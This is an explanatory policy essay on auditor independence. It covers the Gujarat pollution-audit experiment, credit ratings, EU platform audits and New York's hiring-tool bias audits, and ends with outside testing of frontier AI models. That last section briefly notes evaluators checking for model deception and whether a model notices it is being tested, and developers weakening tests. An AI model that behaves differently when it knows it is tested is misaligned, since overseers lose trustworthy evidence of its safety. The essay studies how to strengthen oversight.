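Suppose an auditor finds that a developer's controls fail the agreed criteria. If the auditor reports this, the developer will hire someone else next year, and the auditor will lose future fees worth V. If the auditor passes the developer anyway, it keeps V, but someone may discover the false pass, with probability p. Discovery would cost the auditor L in fines, damages and lost business. The expected cost of a false pass is pL, so the auditor is better off financially reporting the failure only if pL is greater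 than V.

If V is $200,000 and L is $1 million, the chance of discovery has to be above 20% to deter a false pass. At 10%, a false pass costs the auditor $100,000 on average and saves it $200,000. If the auditor also expects to earn $300,000 from advising the same developer, V rises to $500,000 and the chance of discovery has to be above 50%.

A careless AI safety audit may be unlikely to be discovered, because it might come to light only after a serious accident, and many unsafe models will never cause one. If the chance of discovery is 2%, the loss L has to exceed $10 million to outweigh $200,000 in fees, and a small auditing firm may not have $10 million to lose.

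### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to change these incentives comes from factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. In 1996 the state's High Court introduced yearly audits for factories likely to pollute heavily. The factories chose and paid their auditors, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the factory and the state regulator.

The court had added safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification. But factories paid only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

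Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. They randomly divided 473 factories into 240 that kept the old arrangement and 233 that got a new one for two years:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
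3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also ran back-checks on some factories under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 93% of factories were within the legal limit for particles in their smoke, but the back-checks found 59% above it.

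| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| All readings that falsely showed compliance | 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' particle readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-checkers' particle readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more violations under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from more honest firms choosing to take part. Auditors still reported far more readings just below the limit than the back-checkers did, which shows that some false reporting continued.

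About six months after the last audits, factories under the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Almost all of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The size of the effect is uncertain, because it falls to 0.11 standard deviations if the top 1% of readings are capped.

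The regulator's enforcement pattern probably explains why only the dirtiest factories responded. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases, compared with under 10% when pollution was below one and a half times the limit. Honest audits therefore made factories cleaner where the regulator was likely to act on them. When an AI auditor reports only to a committee of the developer's board, there is no such regulator to act on the results.

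Duflo and colleagues could not test the four changes separately. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses helped, but something else could have changed that year. The changes also seem to depend on one another. An auditor could take a higher fee without doing more work if nobody checked, and checks would be less effective if factories could still choose a lenient auditor. Under the old system, auditors made up readings despite certification, rotation and the threat of losing their licence.

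The researchers tentatively estimated that the new system cost about $1,300 per factory and produced benefits of $7,300. They warned that the effect might fade over a longer period, for instance if back-checkers began to collude with auditors.

### Who pays for ratings and factory inspections

Credit rating agencies once sold their ratings to investors, then began charging the companies whose bonds they rated. Moody's switched in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) used the four-year gap to study the effect of the change.

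While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's for the same bonds. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average and the difference disappeared. The increase occurred only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating. This is good evidence that the source of payment affected the ratings, though the comparison does not show which agency had been more accurate.

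Long relationships may cause a similar problem. *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?* (Mählmann, 2011) found that companies that had been with a rating agency longer got better ratings than similar companies but were no less likely to default.

Changing who pays can also replace one bias with another. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, a rating agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Such upgrades help investors who want high returns but face rules that make poorly rated bonds costly to hold. Customers who paid for AI audits could have a similar motive. If a hospital could buy only audited models, it might prefer an auditor that passed the model it already wanted.

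Factory inspections provide a larger sample of audits. Many international brands require suppliers to follow codes of conduct on working conditions and hire inspectors to check. These checks can fail. In 2012, weeks after auditors certified working conditions at a factory in Pakistan, a fire there killed hundreds of people, some of them trapped behind locked emergency exits.

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 inspections by one auditing company, which found an average of 6.5 violations per inspection. The study compared inspections of the same factory and adjusted for other differences, such as team size.

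| Feature of the inspection | Difference in violations reported |
|---|---|
| The factory or its agent paid, rather than the buyer | 8% fewer |
| A team member had inspected the factory before | 4% fewer |
| The team's best-trained member had taken one more course in auditing | 2% more |
| The team was all female, rather than all male | 6% more |
| The team was mixed, rather than all male | 7% more |

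Graduate degrees made no significant difference. Nobody knows how many violations each factory really had, so a longer list could reflect a more thorough inspector or a fussier one. The effect of payment is much smaller than the change in Gujarat. All the inspectors worked for one company, so the comparison could not show what happens when a factory chooses a more lenient company.

### Yearly audits of the largest online platforms

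Europe has already tried, on a large scale, having technology companies pay for their own audits. The Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms, requires a yearly audit of platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Their duties include explaining how their recommendation algorithms work and assessing whether their services endanger public health or elections. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta 2026) explains that the platforms commission and fund the audits, though the law forbids conflicts of interest and limits how long an auditor can stay with a platform.

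The auditor's opinion on each duty is positive, positive with comments, or negative. One negative opinion makes the overall opinion negative. The platform then has a month to explain what it will do. It can reject a recommendation if it gives reasons and proposes another way to comply.

Three large accounting and consulting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, published in late 2024. FTI Consulting audited X, and Holistic AI audited Wikipedia. Tech Policy Press' *5 things to know about the Digital Services Act's first risk assessments* notes that many of the firms already had relationships with the platforms.

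Auditors did find fault with their clients. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers 23 services audited in the second round, and 19 of them received a negative overall opinion. Snapchat's opinion was positive with comments, the pornography site Stripchat's was fully positive, and Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion. These results are less harsh than they sound, because a single failure is enough for a negative overall opinion. Where auditors reached a conclusion on an individual duty, 79% of opinions were positive, 15% were positive with comments and 6% were negative.

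The auditors most often faulted platforms on a fairly concrete duty, telling people promptly what the platform decided about content they reported and how they can challenge the decision. On that duty, 43% of the auditors' opinions were negative. None were negative on the duties concerning recommendation algorithms.

Auditors also declined to judge some of the most important duties. In the second round, they could not reach a conclusion on 17–18% of the main duties to assess and reduce risks to society. In the first round, EY gave no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's duties because the European Commission was investigating them. EY argued that the Commission might have contrary evidence that EY had not seen.

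*Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) found no legal basis for these gaps. An auditor could state what the available evidence showed and let the Commission reach its own conclusion later. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) traces the practice to guidance from an industry group to which EY, Deloitte and KPMG belong. Albert suspects that auditors feared legal trouble if the Commission later contradicted them.

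FTI did assess whether X met the duties under investigation, and gave negative opinions on how X assessed and reduced risks. For example, X said it had a separate assessment of risks from its use of data, but did not give it to FTI. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, citing the investigation, and then replaced FTI with BDO, a member of the industry group. BDO gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation. X was free to change auditors and may have had other reasons for doing so, but the change shows how a platform that receives unfavourable findings can switch to an auditor that gives none on the same duties.

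The share of negative opinions on individual duties fell from 11% to 6% between the two rounds. Platforms may have complied better, but the share also falls when the next auditor declines to give an opinion on a duty that previously received a negative one. The second round also included new platforms, and KPMG, which published the comparison, is one of the auditors.

Holznagel also criticised what the auditors checked. Under its contract with Meta, EY would not interpret the law, so it often used Meta's own definitions. For instance, Meta defined a "timely" response to a complaint as one within 72 hours. The law allowed platforms to supply these benchmarks, which Claire Pershan of the Mozilla Foundation, quoted by Zornetta, called an "answer key against which auditors will grade their homework". EY also gave no assurance on the design or operation of YouTube's algorithms because algorithms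 might not work as intended, which Holznagel thought was a reason to test them.

The audits were still of some use because they revealed the platforms' definitions, which researchers and regulators can now dispute. But DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* found that auditors judged that all eight platforms it examined complied with a rule on advertising by influencers, even though the auditors had interpreted the rule in different ways. Clean opinions from different auditors may therefore not mean the same thing.

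By December 2025, the Commission had not said whether auditors could skip duties that were under investigation. That month it fined X €120 million for breaching transparency duties, after an investigation it had begun in 2023. Albert concluded that the audits were adding little to the enforcement of duties on risks to society.

### Design choices for AI audits

| Choice | How it could help | Main cost |
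|---|---|---|
| An outside body selects the auditor | Leniency no longer wins clients, so V falls | The auditor may lack the right expertise |
| A common fund pays a flat fee | The developer cannot reward a good result | If the fee is too low, the auditor may skip tests |
| Rotation | The auditor has fewer future fees to protect | Each new auditor must learn the developer's systems |
| Cooling-off periods between jobs | Auditors have less reason to please a future employer | Fewer experts are available |
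| Accreditation | An auditor has a licence to lose, so L rises | New auditors find it harder to enter the market |
| Publication | Outsiders can spot mistakes, so p rises | Reports may expose secrets or security weaknesses |
| Liability for careless audits | L rises | Auditors may decline to give opinions |
| An overseer that checks auditors | Both p and L rise | The overseer needs money, experts and independence of its own |

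Selection probably matters most. If a developer can dismiss a critical auditor, other safeguards have to overcome the auditor's fear of losing the work. A public body could instead draw the auditor at random from a list of qualified firms that have no financial ties to the developer. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year when an auditor needs time to understand a client. If the term were fixed at, say, four years, with no renewal or early dismissal, an auditor couldn't win more audits from that client by being lenient. It could still hope for consulting work, so the rules would have to ban that.

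Developers could still pay for audits through a compulsory levy, the same kind that could fund an industry standards body. But someone would have to set the auditor's fee, which would be harder than for pollution readings because AI audits vary more in difficulty.

The case for rotating auditors is weaker on its own. Gujarat already rotated them, and most of the false reporting happened anyway. The evidence from factory inspections is about individual inspectors returning to the same factory, so an auditing firm could also keep the client but change the staff it sends, which would preserve what the firm has learned.

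Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move in either direction between developers and auditors. In AI, this could rule out many qualified auditors, because many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for the few companies that build them. A ban on auditing a former employer would exclude fewer people than a ban on auditing any developer.

Accreditation should test whether people can audit, since training in auditing predicted how many violations factory inspectors found, while degrees did not. The accreditor also needs to be independent. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning a Standards Authority that would certify auditors, which would give these companies influence over who may audit them.

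Brundage and colleagues would let auditors publish a summary while the developer's board, and sometimes a regulator, received the full report. A public summary should at least state what the auditor examined, what it declined to judge and why. A developer that changes auditors could also be required to publish its reasons and the previous auditor's response.

Liability works only up to a point, because a small firm cannot pay damages larger than its assets and insurance, and auditors who fear being wrong may stay silent, as some did in Europe. The law could protect auditors who make an honest mistake after competent work but penalise those who invent evidence or skip tests. It could also require auditors to give a provisional conclusion when they have enough evidence for one.

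Brundage and colleagues suggest modelling the overseer of AI auditors on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit body that oversees the auditors of companies listed on American stock markets. The PCAOB can decide who may audit these companies, investigate auditors and fine them. The AI version would set standards with the government's approval and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Oversight can find serious misconduct, though not always quickly. In November 2025 a British regulator fined BDO £6.5 million for faking audit evidence over several years, in a case unrelated to X.

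A body overseeing AI audits could also use back-checks like Gujarat's. A second team, perhaps from a government institute, could repeat a random sample of the auditor's tests on the same version of a model. The second team would also need access to the model, and back-checks would work best for measurable results, such as how often a model's safeguards fail. It would be much harder to check a judgement that a board oversees safety well. Bonuses for matching the second team's figures could lead auditors to neglect anything that can't be measured.

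### The case for keeping auditee-pays

A developer that chooses its auditor can pick one that has the right expertise and that it trusts with secrets. Because the developer also pays, the audit can start before any government has set up a fund or a selection body, which matters when companies have less than a month left to hire an auditor. A government that chose the auditors might favour political allies or use audits to pressure a company it disliked.

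Auditors also have a reputation to protect. Even under the old system in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more. The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) makes a related argument in defence of the model in credit ratings, pointing out that lower-rated securities defaulted more often than higher-rated ones, even among the mortgage-backed securities at the centre of the 2008 financial crisis. But ratings can put securities in the right order and still all be too generous. A generous standard could be a serious problem in an audit used to decide whether an AI model is safe enough to release.

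These advantages are a good reason to let developers pay their own auditors at first, but a weak reason to let them dismiss auditors freely or keep the conclusions private. Developers could reasonably start by choosing an auditor from an accredited list, signing a fixed-term contract and accepting random back-checks. Random assignment could follow once there are enough qualified auditors. Brundage and colleagues also call for standard contracts to stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor, and for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. No experiment has compared these arrangements for AI, so a regulator that introduces them could assign some audits to each arrangement and have a second team check the results.

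## Auditing a hiring tool for bias in New York City

Since July 2023, New York City employers that use software to screen job applicants have needed an independent audit of that software for bias by sex and race. The city's *Local Law 144 of 2021* was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024). Employers must publish the results, so researchers have been able to study what compulsory AI audits contain.

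### What the law requires

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to give applicants a score, rank, category or recommendation. The software must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion. The city's rules define that phrase narrowly, so an employer needs an audit only if it relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other single factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

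Suppose two companies use the same résumé-scoring tool to decide whom to interview. The first gives the tool's score 40% of the weight and experience and exam results 30% each, so it needs an audit. The second doesn't need one because it gives all three equal weight.

The law applies to jobs based at least part-time in a city office, to remote jobs attached to a city office, and to employment agencies in the city. It does not cover tools that search résumé databases or invite people to apply, because the people these tools find or invite have not yet applied for a job.

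The auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. The city does not license auditors or keep a list of approved ones. Employers and vendors can choose and pay their own auditors, which creates a conflict of interest. If there is no audit, the employer is responsible, not the vendor.

Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit on its website, including the audit's date, the source of the data, the results for each group and the number of applicants whose race or sex was unknown. At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer must also tell applicants who live in the city that it will use the tool and what the tool assesses. A general notice on its careers page is enough.

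The notice must explain how to ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a right to opt out, but the city's rules contain no such right. An applicant who objects to the tool may have to apply elsewhere.

A first violation costs up to $500 and each later one between $500 and $1,500. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, and Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year.

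**Local Law 144 does not require an employer to do anything about a disparity.** If an audit found that a tool selected men twice as often as women, the employer could publish the result and keep using the tool without breaching Local Law 144. The employer might still breach federal, state or city laws against discrimination. By contrast, Illinois's human rights law has explicitly prohibited discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 2026, and it also requires notice (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026).

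### Working out the impact ratio

An auditor first calculates each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward. Dividing that rate by the rate of the most-selected group gives the impact ratio. In this invented example there are two groups:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 60 | 30% | 1.00 |
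| B | 100 | 21 | 21% | 0.70 |

Group B's ratio is 21% divided by 30%, or 0.70. US federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, calls this four-fifths rule only a rule of thumb. Group B would have reached 0.8 if the tool had selected three more of its members.

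A ratio of 0.70 is a reason to investigate the tool, but it doesn't prove discrimination. If the tool treated both groups alike, a gap this large would still arise by chance about one time in ten. The same ratio with ten times as many applicants in each group would be very unlikely to arise by chance. The law does not require auditors to report how likely a gap is to arise by chance.

The ratio is least reliable for small groups. Suppose group C has eight applicants. If the tool selects two of them, the group's rate is 25% and its ratio is 0.83. If it selects one, the rate is 12.5% and the ratio is 0.42. If it selects three, group C has the highest rate, 37.5%, and the auditor compares the other groups against it. Group A's ratio then falls from 1.00 to 0.80 and group B's from 0.70 to 0.56, although their selection rates have not changed.

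An auditor may leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This exception would not apply to Group C, which makes up 2.6%. In a sample of 100,000 people, an auditor could leave out a group of 1,900, which is large enough to give a reliable rate. Wright and colleagues found that the audits they examined omitted 20% of impact ratios under this exception, mostly those of Indigenous groups.

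Some tools only score applicants and leave the employer to choose a cut-off. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median of all applicants. This can hide a large disparity among the top scorers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is then 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 18 of those are men, it selects 18% of the men and 2% of the women, a ratio of 0.11.

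### What the published audits contain

The city keeps no public register of audits, so researchers had to search for them on hundreds of websites. In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues found 116 audits published by November 2024, in 44 reports from 31 organisations. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

Of the 116 audits, 53% included at least one ratio below 0.8. Small groups can produce low ratios by chance, and an audit can contain 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and 14 for combinations of the two. The 53% figure therefore doesn't show that half the tools were biased. But an audit with no ratio below 0.8 isn't good evidence that a tool is fair either, mainly because of problems with the data.

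**Missing demographic data.** In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Suppose that in the first example another 20 applicants had not stated their race. If all of them belonged to group B and the tool rejected them all, B's selection rate would be 21 out of 120, or 17.5%, and its ratio would be 0.58. If the tool selected them all, B's rate would be 41 out of 120, or 34%, which is higher than A's.

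Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that gave enough information. In the worst case, where all the missing applicants belonged to one group, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that this case is unlikely. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the rest, the figure fell to 28%. Some audits lacked data on race or sex for far more applicants than they had it for. The city does not let auditors use software to guess the missing data.

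Another problem is that an employer can rely on an audit that pools data on applicants from several employers, as long as it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. There is no minimum contribution, and the employers need not be hiring for similar jobs.

Suppose an employer's tool selects 30 of 100 men and 10 of 100 women, so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.33. The employer adds these results to a pool in which other employers selected 1,470 of 4,900 men and 1,470 of 4,900 women. The combined rates are 30% for men and 29.6% for women, so the employer can publish a ratio of 0.99.

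Readers often can't tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer that posted it. Gerchick and colleagues thought the audits that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted for tools from the vendor HireVue probably included results from the same underlying analyses. The law allows this, but readers may learn very little from such an audit about how any one of those companies hires.

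If there isn't enough data from real use of the tool, auditors can use test data instead. The city set no requirements for the quality of test data. About 16% of the reports used it, and in some of them the auditor had made up applicants' scores at random. Random scores will usually produce similar results for every group, whatever the tool does to real applicants. In another case, the test data produced exactly equal selection rates for all groups.

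Auditors also have considerable freedom in what they examine. Cen and Alur's *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the law does not specify whether the audit should cover the tool alone or the whole decision process around it. Auditors can leave out data from particular periods if the employer discloses the omission.

Many audits failed to meet even the clear requirements. In 86% of them, Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date when the employer began using the tool, although the law requires it. More than half contained a ratio above 1, which should be impossible if the auditor compares every group with the most-selected group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even though it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool on anything.

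### Why a missing audit proves nothing

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues asked 155 students at Cornell University to search the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for work. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers to ask what the students had missed.

| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice to applicants |
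|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

The 95% of employers with no audit on their websites were not necessarily breaking the law. An employer might lawfully have posted nothing because it doesn't use such a tool, or because it has decided that the tool doesn't count for enough in its decisions to be covered. It might also never have heard of the law, still be looking for an auditor, have hidden a bad result, or have posted the audit where nobody could find it. Researchers can't tell these cases apart from outside, so they can count the employers that comply but not the ones that should. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

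Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Outsiders can't check this, because whether the law applies depends on how much weight each employer gives the tool. Some employers told applicants that they did not rely solely on automated tools, which is not enough for an exemption. One posted an audit with a long disclaimer saying its tool was not covered.

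The sample came mostly from employers that had hired Cornell graduates, so it is weaker evidence about shops, restaurants and warehouses. The search also took place only a few months after enforcement began. But a year after the Cornell search began, Gerchick and colleagues still had only 31 organisations on their list.

In the Cornell study, only nine of the 386 ratios in employers' published audits fell below 0.8. Auditors interviewed by Lara Groves and colleagues for *Auditing Work* (2024) gave a less reassuring account. According to Wright and colleagues, people in the industry said that many of the tools on the market, and perhaps most, violated the four-fifths rule. Several audit firms said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it.

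These accounts are auditors' recollections rather than counts. Auditors gain if hiring tools seem to need more auditing, but they had little reason to invent clients who hid their results. The Cornell researchers also know of one employer that took down an audit showing ratios below 0.8 in two areas, though the employer may have stopped using the tool in New York.

An employer has a plausible reason to hide a bad result, because publishing an impact ratio of 0.6 gives the EEOC and rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination case, which could cost more than the city's fines. So the published audits probably make hiring tools look fairer than they are.

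As Gerchick and colleagues report, the auditors whom Groves and colleagues interviewed also had trouble getting the data they needed. They worried that the law was vague enough to let unscrupulous firms pick favourable data. Vendors usually hold the data, but the law makes employers responsible for the audit. Groves and colleagues also examined public comments on the city's draft rules, and found that industry lobbying had influenced the definition of a covered tool and the omission of age, disability and pregnancy from the audits.

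### How the city enforced the law

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144 mainly by responding to complaints. In September 2024 it told Columbia News Service that it had received none (*City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*, 2024). Applicants are unlikely to complain about a tool they don't know exists, and even those who knew would have had difficulty reaching the right office.

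In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% never reached the department, according to DLA Piper. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

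The department had also examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, on issues such as the auditor's independence, the data and how the company posted the results. The department had mostly not used its own investigation procedures or consulted the city's technology office.

All 32 companies were already in research by Cornell or the American Civil Liberties Union because they had published audits. The review therefore shows that the department missed faults in audits that anyone could read, but not how many companies should have published an audit and didn't. Wright and colleagues thought that the department had no power to investigate without a complaint, but the Comptroller concluded that it had this power and rarely used it.

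The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, including better handling of complaints and stronger reviews of audits. But it declined to find out why there were so few complaints or to set up a process for detecting unreported violations. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement, but their account agrees with DLA Piper's on the main findings.

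The department has since gained a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a research division that can handle complex data. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, describes Sam Levine, the commissioner for the ten months to November 2026, as an aggressive enforcer who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. It advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that the city's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws.

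This could fix careless reviews fairly quickly. It is less clear whether the department will now look for employers that stay silent, or how high hiring tools rank among its priorities, which include hidden fees and hard-to-cancel subscriptions.

### What a better-drafted law could fix

| Cause of failure | What new drafting could do | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| **Scope:** employers judge for themselves whether the law covers them | Cover every tool that scores or ranks applicants, whatever weight the employer gives it | Some employers would hide their tools |
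| **Metric:** the ratio is unstable for small groups and may ignore the real cut-off | Require ratios at the cut-off each employer uses, with a margin of error | Small groups would still be hard to assess |
| **Data:** gaps, pooling and invented test data | Require each employer's own results beside the pooled ones, and set standards for test data | Applicants may not state their race or sex |
| **Enforcement:** the city waits for complaints and checks audits poorly | Make employers file every audit in a public register | Somebody has to pay for competent staff |

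Reform should start with the law's scope, because better audits do little good if the employers with the worst results can avoid publishing them. Wright and colleagues propose defining covered tools by what they do, so that two employers using the same tool have the same duties. A law could go further and make every large employer declare each year whether it uses such a tool. Failing to declare would then be a violation, and the department could check a sample of the declarations.

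The narrow definition gives employers a reason to rely less on automated scores, and it exempts those that use the scores only as a minor factor. But it also lets an employer avoid the audit by describing its process differently, without changing what happens to applicants.

A register would also prevent employers from replacing an old audit with a new one at the same web address, as Gerchick and colleagues saw some do. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025), written by employees of a company that makes software for complying with the law, lists the data requirements, the impact ratio and the range of groups among the law's problems.

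The hardest question is what should happen after a bad result. Wright and colleagues suggest setting a minimum impact ratio, even an arbitrary one. A strict minimum of 0.8 would fail a tool for rejecting one more person in a group of 8, so the law would have to allow for chance. A minimum would also give employers a stronger reason to hide bad results, at least until the law's scope was clearer.

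Lawmakers could instead bar the use of published bad results against employers in court, though this would take evidence away from people who had suffered discrimination. A city could not grant that protection against federal claims. It also has limited power over vendors based elsewhere, so only a state or federal law could easily make them supply data to auditors. The EU AI Act puts duties on the makers of hiring systems themselves.

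### Whether the law changed hiring

No published study appears to show that Local Law 144 has made hiring in New York fairer or less fair. Wright and colleagues concluded that nobody could tell from the audits, because employers choose which results outsiders see. Comparing audits from year to year doesn't solve this, because many have no follow-up. Of the 25 reports from 2023 that Gerchick and colleagues found, only 13 were followed by another in 2024, and some of those seemed to use data from the same period as the earlier report.

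There is a little evidence that the law changed employers' conduct. One company told the Cornell researchers that it had stopped using automated hiring tools for jobs in New York but still used them elsewhere. The researchers think the law is most likely to help by making employers consider whether they need such tools at all. But if a company drops its software, people make the decisions instead. They may be more or less biased than the software, and the law doesn't require an audit of their decisions.

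Researchers could measure the law's effect if they had employers' records. The law applies to a job in New York but not to the same company's job in Boston, so they could use the difference-in-differences method again to compare how each group's chances of an interview changed in the two cities after July 2023. This would miss any effect on companies that changed their practices everywhere, and employers would need to have kept records from before the law. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees, which could be a chance to request these records if the study also covers rejected applicants.

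## Assessing a frontier AI developer from outside

An auditor in New York can calculate a hiring tool's impact ratio from a table of applicants, but nobody has a comparable number for the safety of a frontier AI model. The company that built the model holds most of the evidence and usually decides how much of it outsiders see.

### Who assesses frontier models now

Government institutes and small non-profits do most of this work. The UK AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has much less. Among the non-profits, METR has 21 to 50 staff. Apollo Research, with 15 to 20, looks mainly for deception, and SecureBio tests for biological dangers. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on assessing frontier AI from outside.

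Developers take part voluntarily. CAISI made agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and later with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to California Insider's *Trump signs order seeking voluntary review of top AI models*. Trump's 2026 executive order seeks 30 days' government access to frontier models before release. An early draft would have made access compulsory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

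In August 2026 companies went to the White House to review a draft framework for vetting models. Fortune's *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reports that the government had no plans to publish the framework and would share its details only with selected companies. If a developer announces that its model has been through this review, customers can't tell what the reviewers looked for.

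Brundage and colleagues found that outside testers rarely got access to a model more than a few weeks before launch, and often had only days to test it. Some developers changed the model during the tests, limited how many questions testers could ask, or switched to a weaker version when their computers were busy, without telling the testers. Aviation regulators, by comparison, take months to certify an aircraft.

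Each developer negotiates its own confidential contract with each evaluator, covering what the evaluator may examine and publish. Google DeepMind often mentions outside testers in its reports without naming them. An evaluator needs the developer's goodwill to test the next model, which is a reason to soften criticism even if the developer doesn't pay it. In December 2025 several evaluators founded the AI Evaluator Forum, whose first standard requires them to disclose conflicts of interest and the limits on their access.

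Early access matters because a developer needs time to fix what testers find, as some developers did after tests by the British and American institutes. A developer that learns of a flaw three days before launch may only have time to adjust a filter. Timing mattered even more for gpt-oss because OpenAI published the model's weights, which nobody can then withdraw. OpenAI let outside reviewers read early drafts of its risk assessment, and they responded with criticisms and recommendations.

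### What each kind of access can show

| Access | What the assessor sees | What the assessor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only ("black-box") | The model's answers | The model did something dangerous at least once, or did not in these tests |
| Partial view inside ("gray-box") | Its written reasoning, or the probabilities of different answers | Why it probably gave an answer, and whether it mentioned being tested |
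| Full view inside ("white-box") | Its weights and all its internal activity | Whether it has abilities that its answers don't reveal |
| Training records and logs | Data, code, past test results and use of computing power | Whether the developer's account of training and testing is accurate |
| Staff and governance papers | Interviews, minutes and release decisions | Whether people followed the company's policy |

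These conclusions are seldom certain. The worst behaviour testers find is only a lower limit on how badly a model can behave, because someone more skilled or patient might get it to do something worse. Researchers also can't yet interpret everything they see inside a model.

When a model refuses a dangerous request, a tester who sees only the answer can't tell whether the model is able to fulfill it. Developers can solve this by giving testers a version trained to be helpful without refusing. Testers can then measure what a criminal would gain by getting around the safeguards.

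Records of computing power use help auditors look for undisclosed models. Suppose a company's chips ran for 10 million hours in a year, and its declared training runs and products account for 8 million. The auditor should ask how the company used the other 2 million, which may have gone to small experiments.

Until 2026, hardly any outsiders had access to training data, model internals or even basic documents about training. According to Brundage and colleagues, the only additional things outsiders received in the deepest trials were some of the model's written reasoning, versions of the model that don't refuse requests, a few internal documents, one staff interview and private assurances from the company. Developers say they need such information to be confident in their own safeguards, so it is hard to see how an outsider could be as confident without it.

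### The four AI Assurance Levels

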